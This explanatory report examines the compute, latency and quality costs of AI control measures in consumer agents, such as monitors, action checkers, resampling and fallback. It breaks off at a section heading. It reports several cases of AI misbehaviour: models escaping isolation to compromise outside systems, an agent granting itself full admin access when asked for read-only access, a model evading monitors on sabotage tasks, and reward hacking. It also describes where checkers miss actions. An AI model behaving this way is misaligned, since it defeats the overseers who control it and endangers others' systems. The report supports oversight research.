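# The costs of AI control measures in consumer products and the pressure to cut them

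## What are AI control measures, and where do consumers meet them?

AI control is the part of AI safety that aims to limit the harm a model can do even if it is pursuing goals of its own. A control measure is a check or limit that a developer puts around a model and that works without relying on the model's good intentions. In 2026 these measures moved into consumer products, above all into agents, which are models that act for their users, for example by running commands, sending messages or buying things. The measures use computing power, make people wait, and sometimes give users a weaker answer or stop harmless work. Companies that sell these products therefore have a commercial reason to keep the measures light, and the strength of that reason depends largely on how big the costs are.

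### Why developers check models they have already trained

Developers train their models before release so that they are inclined to behave well. A control measure limits what can happen if that training did not work, without changing the model itself. Similarly, a bank tries to hire honest cashiers but still counts the money in their tills.

The main argument for checks is that AI models have failed in ways their developers did not foresee. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), from ChatGPT's developer OpenAI, describes one example. During limited internal use, a model built for long tasks failed in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and restored it, still limited, only after writing new tests, improving the training and adding monitoring of whole runs.

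A more serious case occurred in July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests for which OpenAI had reduced the safeguards. Its models got past the controls that should have isolated them and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had instructed the agents to target Hugging Face. The incident is evidence that a trained model can overstep its limits, but because the safeguards had been reduced, it provides little evidence of how well the checks in products work. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concludes from later tests that the safeguards then running in its products would have prevented the incident.

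OpenAI still puts training first. Its *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release of its model GPT-6 Astra in September, calls alignment (getting a model to want what its developers and users intend) the "primary lever" and describes monitoring as an additional layer. The company's stated goal is for future models to be so well aligned that the checks never trigger. As training improves, harmful actions become rarer, but the checker still has to read just as many actions, and a growing share of what it stops is likely to be harmless. Because the failures it guards against are rare, the checker will look like pure expense on most days.

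An opposing worry is that such fixes hide a deeper problem. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, wrote that a developer who patches one marginal issue after another is "sitting on a time bomb". This concern seems valid, since stopping a bad action does not improve the model that attempted it, but it is a stronger argument against relying on patches and checks alone than against having them.

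### Four measures and what each costs the user

Four kinds of measure account for most of what a user is likely to notice.

Fallback means passing a request from the strongest model to a weaker one. For control, the weaker model should be a trusted model, one that its developer is confident is not working against the people it serves. Trusted models are usually weaker because a less capable model is less able to carry out a plan of its own, so its developer needs less evidence to trust it. Fallback lowers the quality of the answers users get. They may not notice this on easy requests, but they may have bought the subscription for the strongest model's answers to hard ones.

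Resampling means having a model produce an answer or action more than once before the product uses one. If a model misbehaves only occasionally, it will usually behave properly on a second attempt, and a large difference between the two attempts can be a warning sign. Two attempts take roughly twice the computing of one. The user also waits about twice as long if the attempts run one after the other, but not if they run at the same time.

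In review, a program or second model checks an answer or action and can stop it. If the check has to finish before anything goes ahead, the user waits for it. A developer can remove this delay by running the check in the background while the agent continues, but the user loses some protection. OpenAI monitors its agents this way. *Misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI's guide for software developers, states that an action may already have finished by the time the monitor identifies a concern, and that stopping the agent does not undo it.

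Control measures can also interrupt an agent's work. A checker that flags an action can block it or hold it until a person approves. A blocked agent may find another way to do the task by itself, and the user might lose a few seconds without ever knowing. An agent waiting for approval does nothing until the user comes back, which could be the next morning if the user left it to run overnight.

Products combine these measures, so a single session can involve review, blocking and user approval, each with its own cost. In Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, a checker reviews each action and blocks risky ones. Claude then looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the product goes back to asking the user for approval (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

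### False blocks and misses

A checker can make two kinds of error: a false block, which stops a harmless request or action, and a miss, which lets a harmful one through. Most checkers produce something like a suspicion score, and the developer sets the threshold at which the checker steps in. A lower threshold makes the checker stricter. The table uses invented numbers for one checker at three settings, facing 100 harmful actions and 10,000 harmless ones.

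| Setting | Misses (of 100 harmful actions) | False blocks (of 10,000 harmless actions) |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 40 | 10 |
| Middle | 15 | 100 |
| Strict | 5 | 500 |

As the checker gets stricter, each additional harmful action it catches comes with more false blocks. Moving from the lenient to the middle setting catches 25 more harmful actions and adds 90 false blocks, or fewer than four for each additional catch. Moving from middle to strict catches ten more and adds 400 false blocks, or forty for each. At the strict setting, the checker blocks 595 actions, 500 of them harmless, so a user who assumes that a block is a mistake will be right about five times in six. In a real product, harmful actions are probably much rarer than one in a hundred, so an even larger share of blocks would be mistakes.

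Long tasks make the problem worse. If an agent takes 200 harmless actions during one job, and we assume for simplicity that the checker's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block is about 18% at the lenient setting. It rises to about 87% at the middle setting, where the checker wrongly stops one harmless action in a hundred. An error rate that would hardly bother someone asking a chatbot single questions can therefore interrupt most of an agent's longer jobs.

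All this holds for a given checker. A better one can reduce both misses and false blocks, though it may need more computing. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that more powerful models were better at detecting risk and at working out what the user intended. The system they describe nonetheless ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting, which uses less time and computing than a high one.

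### What is in use in late 2026

Auto mode, Anthropic's name for its automatic action checks, became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the company's main individual and team plans on August 14, 2026. The checks look for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. On October 22 Anthropic announced that they would also become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on those plans, which extended the measure beyond programmers. Users can still choose another mode, and Anthropic recommends that people review the actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

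OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex, its programming agent, in April. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a closed-off area where it may edit certain files and run local commands. When Codex needs to do something outside the sandbox, such as use the network, a separate agent decides whether to allow it, based on what the user asked for and how much harm the action could do. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the roles are separate because training has optimised the main agent to finish the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval step as one more obstacle, while the reviewing agent only has to decide whether to approve the action.

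Both systems replaced the more tiresome practice of asking the user about each such action. Whether a measure counts as a burden depends largely on what the user was doing before. The automatic check reduces the burden on people who used to approve actions by hand, but adds one for people who used to let the agent run with no checks. Both companies report that it stops most of the dangerous actions in their tests.

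In September, OpenAI also added monitoring to all outside use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, at what it called "significant compute cost". By November 18, when OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* appeared, the company was monitoring most internal and external uses of its models, including every internal use involving tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Coverage is not complete because monitoring of outside developers varies with the programming interface they use. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the internal system's layers in order: probes that read the model's internal activity, a reviewing model, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation, and finally people who respond. OpenAI says the system for outside use of Astra parallels the internal one.

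When the monitor flags an action, what the customer sees depends on the product. In ChatGPT and Codex, the task may pause while the user reviews the action. In an application another company built on OpenAI's models, the task stops. OpenAI's help page *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution* states that nobody can resume the conversation. The application's maker may want to show its customer what the agent had done before it stopped.

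According to the companies' descriptions, the main control systems that consumers now meet rely on review, blocking and approval. Two of the four measures, resampling and handing work to a trusted model, are missing from these systems, so evidence about the costs of those two has to come from experiments or from safeguards built for another purpose.

OpenAI itself has questioned how far the deployed systems count as control. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review "should not be understood as a mechanism for protecting against model scheming". Auto-review judges individual requests at the edge of the sandbox, and a scheming model, which strategically hides its intent, might make none that look suspicious. The system is better suited to an agent that is overeager or has followed hostile instructions hidden in a web page or file. Its designers say that scheming also calls for other methods,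 such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. That method has limits too. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain sabotage tasks. Because Auto-review does not depend on the main agent's good intentions, it seems fair to call it a control measure, though a modest one.

### How misuse safeguards differ

Many of the checks that people run into are misuse safeguards, which guard against harmful users, rather than control measures, which guard against a harmful model. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes five current practices: filtering the training data, training the model further after its initial training, monitoring, restricting access, and testing before deployment. It focuses on people who want help with cyberattacks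 or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Developers treat misuse and misalignment separately. OpenAI distinguishes malicious people using Astra from Astra taking unauthorised actions without a malicious user, and calls its measures against such actions "a second layer of defense" behind alignment. The system card for the later GPT-6.2 models, which describes their safety testing, makes the same distinction; Mowshowitz (2026) quotes it at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Similar technology can serve either purpose. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both built checkers in which probes that use little compute read the model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to a larger model. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of research papers, notes that both systems focus on misuse and neither addresses misalignment.

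Evidence from misuse safeguards is still useful for estimating the costs of control measures, because both can delay a user's request, block it or lead to a weaker answer. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, some requests to it went to a weaker model. A switch like this lowers quality by the same amount whatever the reason for it, and often the user could not tell which reason applied. OpenAI says its systems may wrongly flag legitimate work as either cyber misuse or unauthorised behaviour by the model, and in both cases the work slows, pauses or stops.

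Control checks respond to what the model does, whereas misuse checks respond to the topic. False blocks from misuse checks therefore fall on people who work near dangerous subjects, such as biologists and security researchers. Control checks can stop work on ordinary topics too. In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account. The checker stopped it because the action went far beyond the request. False blocks from control measures can thus reach anyone who gives an agent something consequential to do. OpenAI expects some of them to affect long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

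For this reason, figures from misuse safeguards on how annoying or damaging a single block is should apply reasonably well to control measures, but figures on how often blocks happen, and to whom, should not. Figures on computing costs also apply imperfectly, because a misuse check can sometimes process only the user's request, as Google DeepMind's does. A control check has to process the agent's actions, and in OpenAI's monitoring the model's reasoning as well, so the amount of text to process grows as the agent works.

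## How much extra computing do checks and repeated answers need?

The extra computing needed depends on how much computing each check uses and how much more work follows when a checker flags something. A short formula combines the two and explains much of why developers build checkers the way they do.

### A cost formula

Let the computing for one unchecked answer equal 1. Suppose a product checks every answer, and each check costs a share *m* of what the answer cost. The checker flags a share *p* of answers, and the model redraws each flagged answer *k* times. On average the model then produces 1 + *pk* answers per request. If the redrawn answers go through the checker too, each answer costs 1 + *m*, so the total cost per request is:

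(1 + *pk*)(1 + *m*)

With *p* = 5%, *k* = 3 and *m* = 10%, the model produces an average of 1.15 answers per request. Each answer, including its check, takes 1.10 times the computing of an unchecked answer, so a request takes 1.265 times as much, an overhead of 26.5%. Redraws account for 15 percentage points of the overhead, checks on the original answers for 10, and checks on the redraws for 1.5.

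A product that draws four answers to every request and checks them all uses 4 × 1.1 = 4.4 times the computing of a single unchecked answer, an overhead of 340%. Redrawing only the flagged answers gives suspicious requests the same four attempts with less than a third of the total computing. But if the checker misses a harmful answer, that answer goes straight to the user. Drawing several answers every time might have exposed the problem because the answers would differ.

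Since harmful answers are rare, nearly all the flagged ones are harmless, and most of the computing used for redraws results from the checker's mistakes. Suppose a better checker flags 0.5% of answers instead of 5%. Each check could then use almost 25% of the computing needed for an answer, rather than 10%, and the total would still be 1.265 times that of a single unchecked answer. A more accurate checker can therefore save enough computing on redraws to make up for its longer checks, and a developer who picks the checker that uses the least computing per check may end up using more overall.

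The formula is a simplification, because a real product might stop at the first redraw that passes the check. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of being flagged, the model would generate about 1.05 answers per request on average, and the overhead would fall to about 16%. In practice, a request that triggers one flag will often trigger another, so the true overhead would be between 16% and 26.5%.

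For agents, *m* can also rise during a session because the checker has more and more text to read. Developers limit this increase by caching, which means storing the results of processing a text so the model does not have to process it again.

### OpenAI's 20% estimate

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, gives the most prominent figure from a large developer. It reports that the company's monitoring needs extra computing equal to roughly 20% of that used for the inference being monitored. Inference means running a model to produce output, as opposed to training it.

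The estimate covers internal work, not consumer traffic. OpenAI required the monitoring for evaluations and reinforcement learning whenever they involved tools and a model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. After August 7, OpenAI also required monitoring for every other use of Astra with tools, but it had not yet released Astra to the public. A spokesperson said the cost reflected internal research, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

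The monitoring starts with probes that run at every token, the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step. The probes pass possible problems to automated investigators that use progressively more computing. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags a concern. The system can meet that target without holding up each action, so using 20% more computing need not increase waiting time by 20%.

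This estimate is a share of the monitored computing, so if OpenAI monitored half of its inference, the overhead would be 10% of the total. It is also an average across very different kinds of work, and OpenAI says the overhead varies substantially between them. The estimate excludes engineering. In the same document, OpenAI writes that securing its research environments brought "great cost and delays", and that many Astra workloads were still on hold until staff could move them to the new environments.

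OpenAI says the monitoring it added to outside use of Astra in September parallels the internal system, so 20% seems a reasonable first guess for the overhead in a ChatGPT or Codex session in which the model uses tools. The true number could well be lower, because a model in training is still learning how to behave and has rewards to pursue, so it probably triggers the later, more compute-intensive stages more often than a finished model does. The September extension didn't cover plain chats without tools, and their overhead from this kind of monitoring may have been close to zero. OpenAI has also kept changing the system, and its October description covers a later version than the one behind the August estimate.

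### A cheap filter and a careful second look

The main way to save computing is to screen everything with a light filter and run a heavier check only on what the filter flags, as OpenAI's system does. If the filter uses a share *a* of the computing an action needs, flags a share *f* of actions, and the heavier check uses a share *b*, then checking adds *a* + *fb* on average. With invented figures of 2% for the filter and 20% for the heavier check, and with 8.5% of actions flagged, checking adds an average of 3.7% to the computing for each action, compared with 20% if every action got the heavier check alone.

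The 8.5% in that example comes from the error rates Anthropic published in March 2026 for each stage of the checker behind auto mode in Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that most actions never reach the checker. Fixed rules allow the agent to read and search files, and to edit files inside the user's project, where the user can easily review and undo the changes. All other actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages, go to a fast filter. The filter is a model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, instructed to lean towards blocking and to answer with a single token. If it flags an action, the same model checks the action again, this time reasoning step by step before it decides.

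The second stage needs less extra computing than one might expect, because both stages use the same input except for the final instruction, and the model can take almost all of the second prompt from the cache. Anthropic also removes the agent's commentary and the output of its tools, so the checker sees only the user's messages and the agent's actions and has much less to process. When Anthropic put the removed text back, the checker did worse on a test of overeager actions, in which an agent goes further than the user wanted.

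Anthropic measured the checker on three sets of actions.

| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False blocks, 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff's agents | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses, 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses, 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data out | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage checks only the actions that the filter has flagged, so it reduces false blocks but can't catch anything the filter missed. It cleared about 95% of the flagged harmless actions, but also about 11% of the flagged overeager ones, which added to the misses.

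The careful second stage looks worthwhile for computing alone. In every 10,000 harmless actions, it runs 850 times and prevents 810 false blocks. Anthropic says that a false block typically makes the agent retry once. The second stage therefore saves computing overall as long as each run uses less than about 95% of the computing that a retry does, and it also spares users annoyance.

The effect on safety is harder to judge. The 17% miss rate represents about nine missed actions out of 52, five or six more than at a rate of 6.6%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Misses also roughly tripled in the much larger test on synthetic data, although attempts that researchers generate may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. The rise in misses therefore appears to be real, but its size is uncertain.

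More computing would not obviously reduce the misses. A more cautious filter could remove at most the 6.6 points that the filter misses, and it would send more harmless actions to the careful stage, which uses more computing. The rest of the misses come from that careful stage. Anthropic examined the misses and found that in most of them the checker had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it, for example because the user had approved something similar earlier. The company had tried rewording the checker's instructions but had not found a change that did more good than harm.

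### Overheads in research systems

Researchers who build checkers can report computing overhead in more detail than companies usually do. In two systems from 2026, the overhead depends heavily on how often a model has to judge the agent's actions. Both systems mainly guard against outsiders who hijack an agent, but their overhead is relevant to control because they check the agent's actions without assuming it has good intentions.

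Joos and Pradel (2026), in *AgentBouncer*, describe a checker for programming agents. It intercepts system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network. On ordinary software repair tasks with no attack, AgentBouncer added 38% to the cost and 79% to the time, which went from 60 to 108 seconds per task. AgentSentinel, an earlier system they ran on the same tasks, added 364% to the cost and 356% to the time, so a one-minute task would take about four and a half minutes.

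Most of the difference arises because AgentBouncer calls a model 7.8 times per task, while AgentSentinel calls one 63.7 times. A single task produced about 28,000 access decisions. AgentBouncer made almost 97% of them with fixed rules and nearly all the rest by reusing earlier decisions. Joos and Pradel calculated that without these shortcuts, checking one task would have cost about $13 instead of $0.004, and the model would have needed 25.5 hours to make its decisions one after another, compared with 25 seconds.

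These percentages are relative to very cheap tasks. AgentBouncer's 38% was about a third of a cent, on a task that cost roughly one cent without checks. By default, the agent and the checker ran on the same inexpensive model, GPT-5.6 Luna. If the agent had run on a model ten times as expensive, with the same checker, the checks would have added only about 4% to the task's cost. The extra 47 seconds would not have shrunk in the same way. Joos and Pradel suggest using a faster model for the checker. They also consider adding more fixed rules, but warn that this could fit the system too closely to the attacks in their tests.

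*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) reduced the number of model calls further. A small classifier, trained on earlier runs of the same agent, first checks the sequence of actions and the source of each piece of information. A list of known, trusted values settles some of the remaining cases, and a model judges the rest. In tests, the model judged only 3.1% of actions. One judgment took 1.2 seconds and the average task had two actions, so judging every action would have added 2.4 seconds per task, while Agent-Sentry added 0.073 seconds on average.

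An average like this hides an uneven experience, since most tasks would have had no noticeable delay and a few would have had a second or more. The saving matters more on long jobs. At the same rates, an agent that takes 200 actions would wait about seven seconds in total instead of four minutes. (How much people mind such waits is the next section's subject.)

The 3.1% also depended on the kind of agent and the data available. The model judged 1% of a banking agent's actions and 15% of a shopping agent's. Shopping agents often act on information from product pages, which outsiders write, so the classifier had more trouble telling a normal purchase from a manipulated one. The classifier had also learned from at least 5,000 harmless runs of each agent. When Sequeira and colleagues replaced it with hand-written rules, which need far fewer examples, the share of actions sent to the model rose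 to 31%. A large company with years of logs could probably match the 3.1%, while a small one launching a new agent might start out closer to 31%.

Some designs need far more computing because they use extra models throughout the task instead of only at the doubtful points. CaMeL, which uses one model to plan and a second, isolated one to handle outside text, took 26.6 seconds per task in the comparison by Sequeira and colleagues. Agent-Sentry took 4.3 seconds, including the agent's own work.

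At the other extreme, Joos and Pradel found that a checker that reads only the user's request, and reads it once, added almost no computing. Some misuse safeguards work this way, so their low overheads are a poor guide to how much computing control measures will need.

### Is the overhead falling?

The cost of a given check seems to be falling. AgentSentinel and the newer AgentBouncer do a similar job and offer the clearest comparison among these systems. AgentBouncer added about a tenth as much to the monetary cost of the same tasks. Joos and Pradel designed AgentBouncer and also ran the comparison, so other tests might show a smaller gap, but the result is credible because AgentBouncer calls a model far less often.

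Probes are another reason to expect checks to need less computing, because they read activity that the model has already produced. So far the best-documented examples in products are misuse safeguards. *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes the probes from Anthropic and Google DeepMind as practical, already deployed, and offering strong protection for the computing they use. Control measures can get the same savings only if probes can also detect a model's own misbehaviour. In one encouraging result, *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports probes that detect in real time when a model is earning rewards by cheating on a task instead of doing it.

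Even if each check needs less computing, the total may not fall, because developers have been checking more. Before August, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the internal uses and training runs that it considered riskiest. By November, the monitoring covered most uses of its models. If a company monitors a quarter of its computing at an overhead of 20%, monitoring adds 5% to its total computing. If it then halves the overhead but monitors everything, monitoring adds 10%.

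Overhead, as a percentage of the cost of answering, can also rise when answers get cheaper and checks don't. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly cut response costs for guest ChatGPT users*, OpenAI engineers are said to have cut the cost of answering people who use ChatGPT without an account by more than half, so that a few hundred graphics processors were enough to serve them all. If an answer costs one cent and its check a tenth of a cent, the overhead is 10%. If only the answer's cost is halved, the overhead becomes 20%, although the company pays no more for checking. Since a checker is often a language model too, the same engineering may make it cheaper, and the percentage would then stay about the same.

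## How much do users mind the added wait?

Even a check that needs very little computing can keep people waiting, because the product may have nothing to show until the check finishes. Chatbot users wait for the first word, and then for each word after it. People who give an agent a long job mostly wait for the whole job to be done. Checks can lengthen any of these three waits, and people react to each quite differently.

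Chatbots shorten the wait before any text appears by streaming, or showing the text as the model generates it. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) reports that in one research chat tool, the first characters appeared after a median of 0.55 to 2.04 seconds with streaming, depending on the set-up, and 1.29 to 3.09 seconds without it. The difference is larger for long answers.

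The wait between words is usually too short to matter, because models write faster than people read. *Streaming, Fast and Slow* (2025) puts the speed of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, at about 45 words a second. At that speed a 300-word answer is complete in under seven seconds, while someone reading five words a second needs a minute. A checker can work on the later sentences during that minute without delaying the reader.

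### Why checking a complete answer is slow

A product that checks the complete answer before showing it cannot stream the answer as the model writes it. Suppose an answer takes 20 seconds to write and would normally start to appear after one second. With a two-second check at the end, the user waits 22 seconds for the first word, 21 seconds longer than without the check. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) reports that most deployed checkers inspect finished text, so this problem is common.

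A company can avoid the delay by streaming the answer while the check runs and withdrawing the answer if it fails the check. By then the user may have read or copied the harmful part. False blocks also become more irritating, because a harmless answer disappears while someone is reading it. The method doesn't work for an agent's payments or emails, which are harder to undo.

*SentGuard* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the product holds back each sentence until a checker approves it, while the model keeps writing. The user waits for the first sentence to be written and checked, but most later checks can run while the user reads. But the checker has to judge an unfinished answer, which *FreoStream* (2026) links to false blocks. For example, an answer that begins by describing a scam may look harmful until the next sentence explains how to avoid it.

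OpenAI's misuse safeguard for its GPT-5.6 models usually adds no such wait. If probes detect signs of harmful content while the model is writing, the system pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether to block it or let it continue. Most people never see one of these pauses.

Holding back an answer until it is complete may also make it seem worse. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. To save money, the site sometimes reused a stored answer, chosen at random, which appeared almost at once instead of streaming. Among 265 texts that visitors had judged in both forms, the same text won 57% of its decisive votes when it streamed and 29% when it appeared all at once. Voters were also more likely to call the version that appeared all at once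 superficial or incorrect.

The stored answers came without a long wait, so the penalty for a checked answer could be larger or smaller. The penalty also looks avoidable, because a product could display the approved text gradually, at a comfortable reading pace, leaving only the wait for the first word. Chen and colleagues recommend testing this.

### The search-engine experiments

Experiments that Google and Microsoft presented at a 2009 conference contributed a lot to the belief that tiny delays drive users away. Both companies could send a small share of real users to a modified version of their search engine and compare them with everyone else, as Web Performance (2009) explained in its report from the conference.

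Brutlag (2009), in *Speed Matters for Google Web Search*, describes Google's tests, which slowed the results page for four to six weeks.

| Added delay | Change in daily searches per user |
|---|---|
| 100 milliseconds | −0.20% |
| 200 milliseconds (two versions) | −0.29% and −0.30% |
| 400 milliseconds | −0.59% |

The effect grew with time. Users with the 400-millisecond delay made 0.44% fewer searches in the first three weeks and 0.74% fewer in the next three. After Google removed the delay, they still made 0.21% fewer searches on average over the following five weeks. Web Performance reported that a two-second delay at Microsoft's Bing cut revenue per user by more than 4%. DBTA's *Experiments in Web Search Performance* reports that when Bing delayed a page by one second, users took almost two seconds longer to respond.

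These were large, well-controlled experiments, but they are a poor guide to chatbots. A search page in 2009 loaded so quickly that 400 milliseconds was a noticeable share of the total wait, whereas a chatbot often takes many seconds to finish an answer. The more useful lesson may be that habits change slowly, so a half-hour experiment would have missed most of what Google found.

### Experiments with chatbots and voice assistants

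In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 240 people to a chatbot whose first word appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. After that, the text streamed at the same speed for everyone. Participants used the chatbot for three writing tasks or three advice tasks. The delay had no detectable effect on how many prompts they sent or how often they copied the chatbot's text.

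The people with the shortest wait, 2 seconds, gave the lowest ratings. On a seven-point scale, they rated the answers 5.76 for thoughtfulness, compared with 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. They rated usefulness 6.19, compared with 6.44 after 9 seconds. Many of those who noticed a delay assumed that the AI was thinking, and only 7% of them described it as frustrating or disruptive. The effects were small, with delay explaining less than 4% of the variation in either rating. The participants were also paid to finish the tasks, so they had little reason to leave.

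Results from compar:IA, a public website where visitors can leave, look less favorable for a company that wants to add checks. Chen and colleagues examined 324,029 conversations on the site. Because slow answers also tend to be long or difficult ones, the researchers compared answers of similar length from the same model, and used days when a model's servers were busy to isolate the effect of waiting. Each doubling of the wait lowered the chance of a follow-up question by about 1.3 percentage points, from a baseline of 23.1%. Nearly all the loss came from the slowest fifth of conversations. The follow-up rate was almost unchanged up to a typical wait of about 40 seconds, but in the slowest tenth, where the median wait was 111 seconds, it was 3.6 points lower than in the fastest tenth.

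Longer waits earned the answers no detectable credit in the votes, so the higher ratings in the laboratory are a weak argument for delay.

Chen and colleagues also analysed 4.4 million ChatGPT replies from WildChat, a service that gave people free access in exchange for their transcripts. The median reply took six seconds, and here even short delays went with fewer further messages. Their two main estimates imply that when a reply takes five seconds instead of three, the chance that the user sends another message falls by roughly 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points, from an average of 39.2%. Their highest estimate, from comparing replies sent to the same internet address, implies a fall of 2.7 points. The drop was clear for GPT-3.5 models but close to zero for GPT-4-class and later ones. People may be more patient with a better model, though other differences between the two groups could explain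 this. Fewer messages also do not always mean a worse experience, because a user may stop after getting what they needed.

People are much less patient when they talk to a machine. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti et al., 2025), 54 people in virtual reality spoke to nine characters, such as a hotel receptionist and a shop clerk, who replied after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. Every participant experienced all three delays. For 31 participants, the favourite character was one that replied after 1.5 seconds, and for 33, the least favourite was one that took 6.5 seconds. After accounting for other factors, delay explained about 42% of the variation in how quick the characters seemed and about 7% of the variation in willingness to talk to them again.

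Having the characters say something like "Hmm, let's see" made the two longer delays seem shorter but did not significantly improve the other ratings. A loading icon with a sound did not significantly help. Maslych and colleagues cite earlier research that pauses of more than four seconds can signal a breakdown in conversation. A two-second check would extend a reply that normally takes 1.5 seconds to 3.5 seconds, only half a second below that threshold.

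Experiments on delay in coding agents are scarce. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) tested when an assistant should offer code to a programmer, but its two-month trial had only nine active users, all volunteers. A trial like that can't show how most programmers would react to slower agents.

### Long waits that people choose

Many people, however, choose to wait. Chatbot companies offer "fast" and "thinking" modes side by side, and the thinking modes take longer because the model reasons before it answers. Mowshowitz noted in *GPT-5.6* that OpenAI added a higher thinking setting to that model, called Max, and one above it called Ultra, in which the model can start agents to help it. People also leave agents to work for hours. Companies would be unlikely to keep adding slower modes if nobody wanted them.

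The use of slow modes shows that people tolerate long waits, but they may not tolerate every cause of a wait equally. Someone who picks a slow mode expects a better answer in return. A control check almost never improves the answer, so the user sees no benefit from it. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, 14% of those who noticed a delay said that waiting was acceptable if the answer was good. People who choose slow modes are probably also more patient than average, or have harder questions.

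For a long task, though, the reason for the delay may hardly matter, because the delay is a small part of the total time. A two-second check makes a three-second chat answer take five seconds, or 67% longer. If an agent stops for the same check 50 times during a two-hour task, the checks take 100 seconds, or about 1.4% of the two hours, and a user who is away while the agent works will not notice.

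With 1,000 checks instead of 50, the same task would take 33 minutes longer, an increase of 28%. Developers therefore have good reason to skip checks on harmless actions, as Claude Code does when an agent reads a file. Delays also matter more in short agent tasks, especially if the user is watching. The research checker AgentBouncer added 79% to the time taken by tasks that lasted about a minute.

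### OpenAI's notice about extra checks

In 2026, when a request to OpenAI's Codex triggered an additional check for cybersecurity or biology, Codex displayed a message saying that the check could take extra time. Users could wait or retry the request with a faster model, which might be less capable of handling complex requests. OpenAI said in June that the faster model was GPT-5.6 Luna, which did not use the additional check, and that Codex would not switch models through this control unless the user chose to.

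These are misuse checks, not control measures, but they could also slow down ordinary work. If an account had recently sent many requests that OpenAI's systems classified as risky, the checks could temporarily apply to all its requests to the two stronger GPT-5.6 models, whatever the topic.

By the end of July, OpenAI had removed the offer from the help page. *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* still warned that a check could make a response take longer, but told users only that they did not need to do anything while it ran. Neither version said how long a check usually takes. The earlier offer suggests that OpenAI expected at least some people to prefer a weaker answer to a longer wait. The number of users who accepted it would be some of the best available evidence of how much users mind waiting, but OpenAI has not included that figure in these notices.

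### Which products can bear a check every time

Users can easily tolerate a check of a few seconds before each consequential action when an agent works for a long time without supervision. They can probably tolerate one before each answer in slow reasoning modes too, since they already expect to wait and adding two seconds to a 40-second answer lengthens the wait by only 5%.

Ordinary text chat is harder to judge. A two-second check on short answers would probably slightly reduce the number of follow-up messages. A careful company could accept that drop, but it would show up in usage figures. Holding back long answers until they are complete would be much worse, because people would stare at an empty screen for most of the time the model is writing. Checking sentence by sentence, or pausing only when a fast filter detects something, avoids most of that wait.

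A two-second check before every reply would make a voice assistant noticeably worse to talk to. The same delay would probably also hurt tools that suggest code as a programmer types, because a late suggestion is often useless. These products need checks that finish in a fraction of a second or run in the background.

Control checks matter most when a model can act, and actions are usually easier to delay than replies. A voice assistant that books a flight can tell the user straight away that it is working on the booking, then run a two-second check before it pays.

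## What do users lose when a weaker model answers instead?

Falling back to a weaker model lowers the quality of answers rather than delaying them. The average loss is the share of requests sent to the weaker model, multiplied by the quality gap between the two models on those requests. Suppose a product sends 1% of requests to the weaker model, which succeeds on 60% of them, while the strongest model would succeed on 80%. The gap is 20 percentage points, so the average loss over all requests is 0.2 points, which hardly anyone would notice.

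A company that tracks only the average loss can't tell whether it is spread evenly or falls on a few users. If the product sends 1% of every user's requests to the weaker model, each user loses 0.2 points. If it sends half the requests of one user in fifty and none of anybody else's, the average is still 0.2 points, but the affected users lose 10 points each.

General test scores can also be a poor guide to how much users lose. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the model's lead over its other models grew as tasks became longer and more complex. Users therefore lose more than the overall gap in scores implies when a filter mostly catches hard requests. They may lose almost nothing if it mostly catches simple questions, such as what a blood test result means, because the weaker model can answer those about as well.

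### The Claude Fable 5 launch

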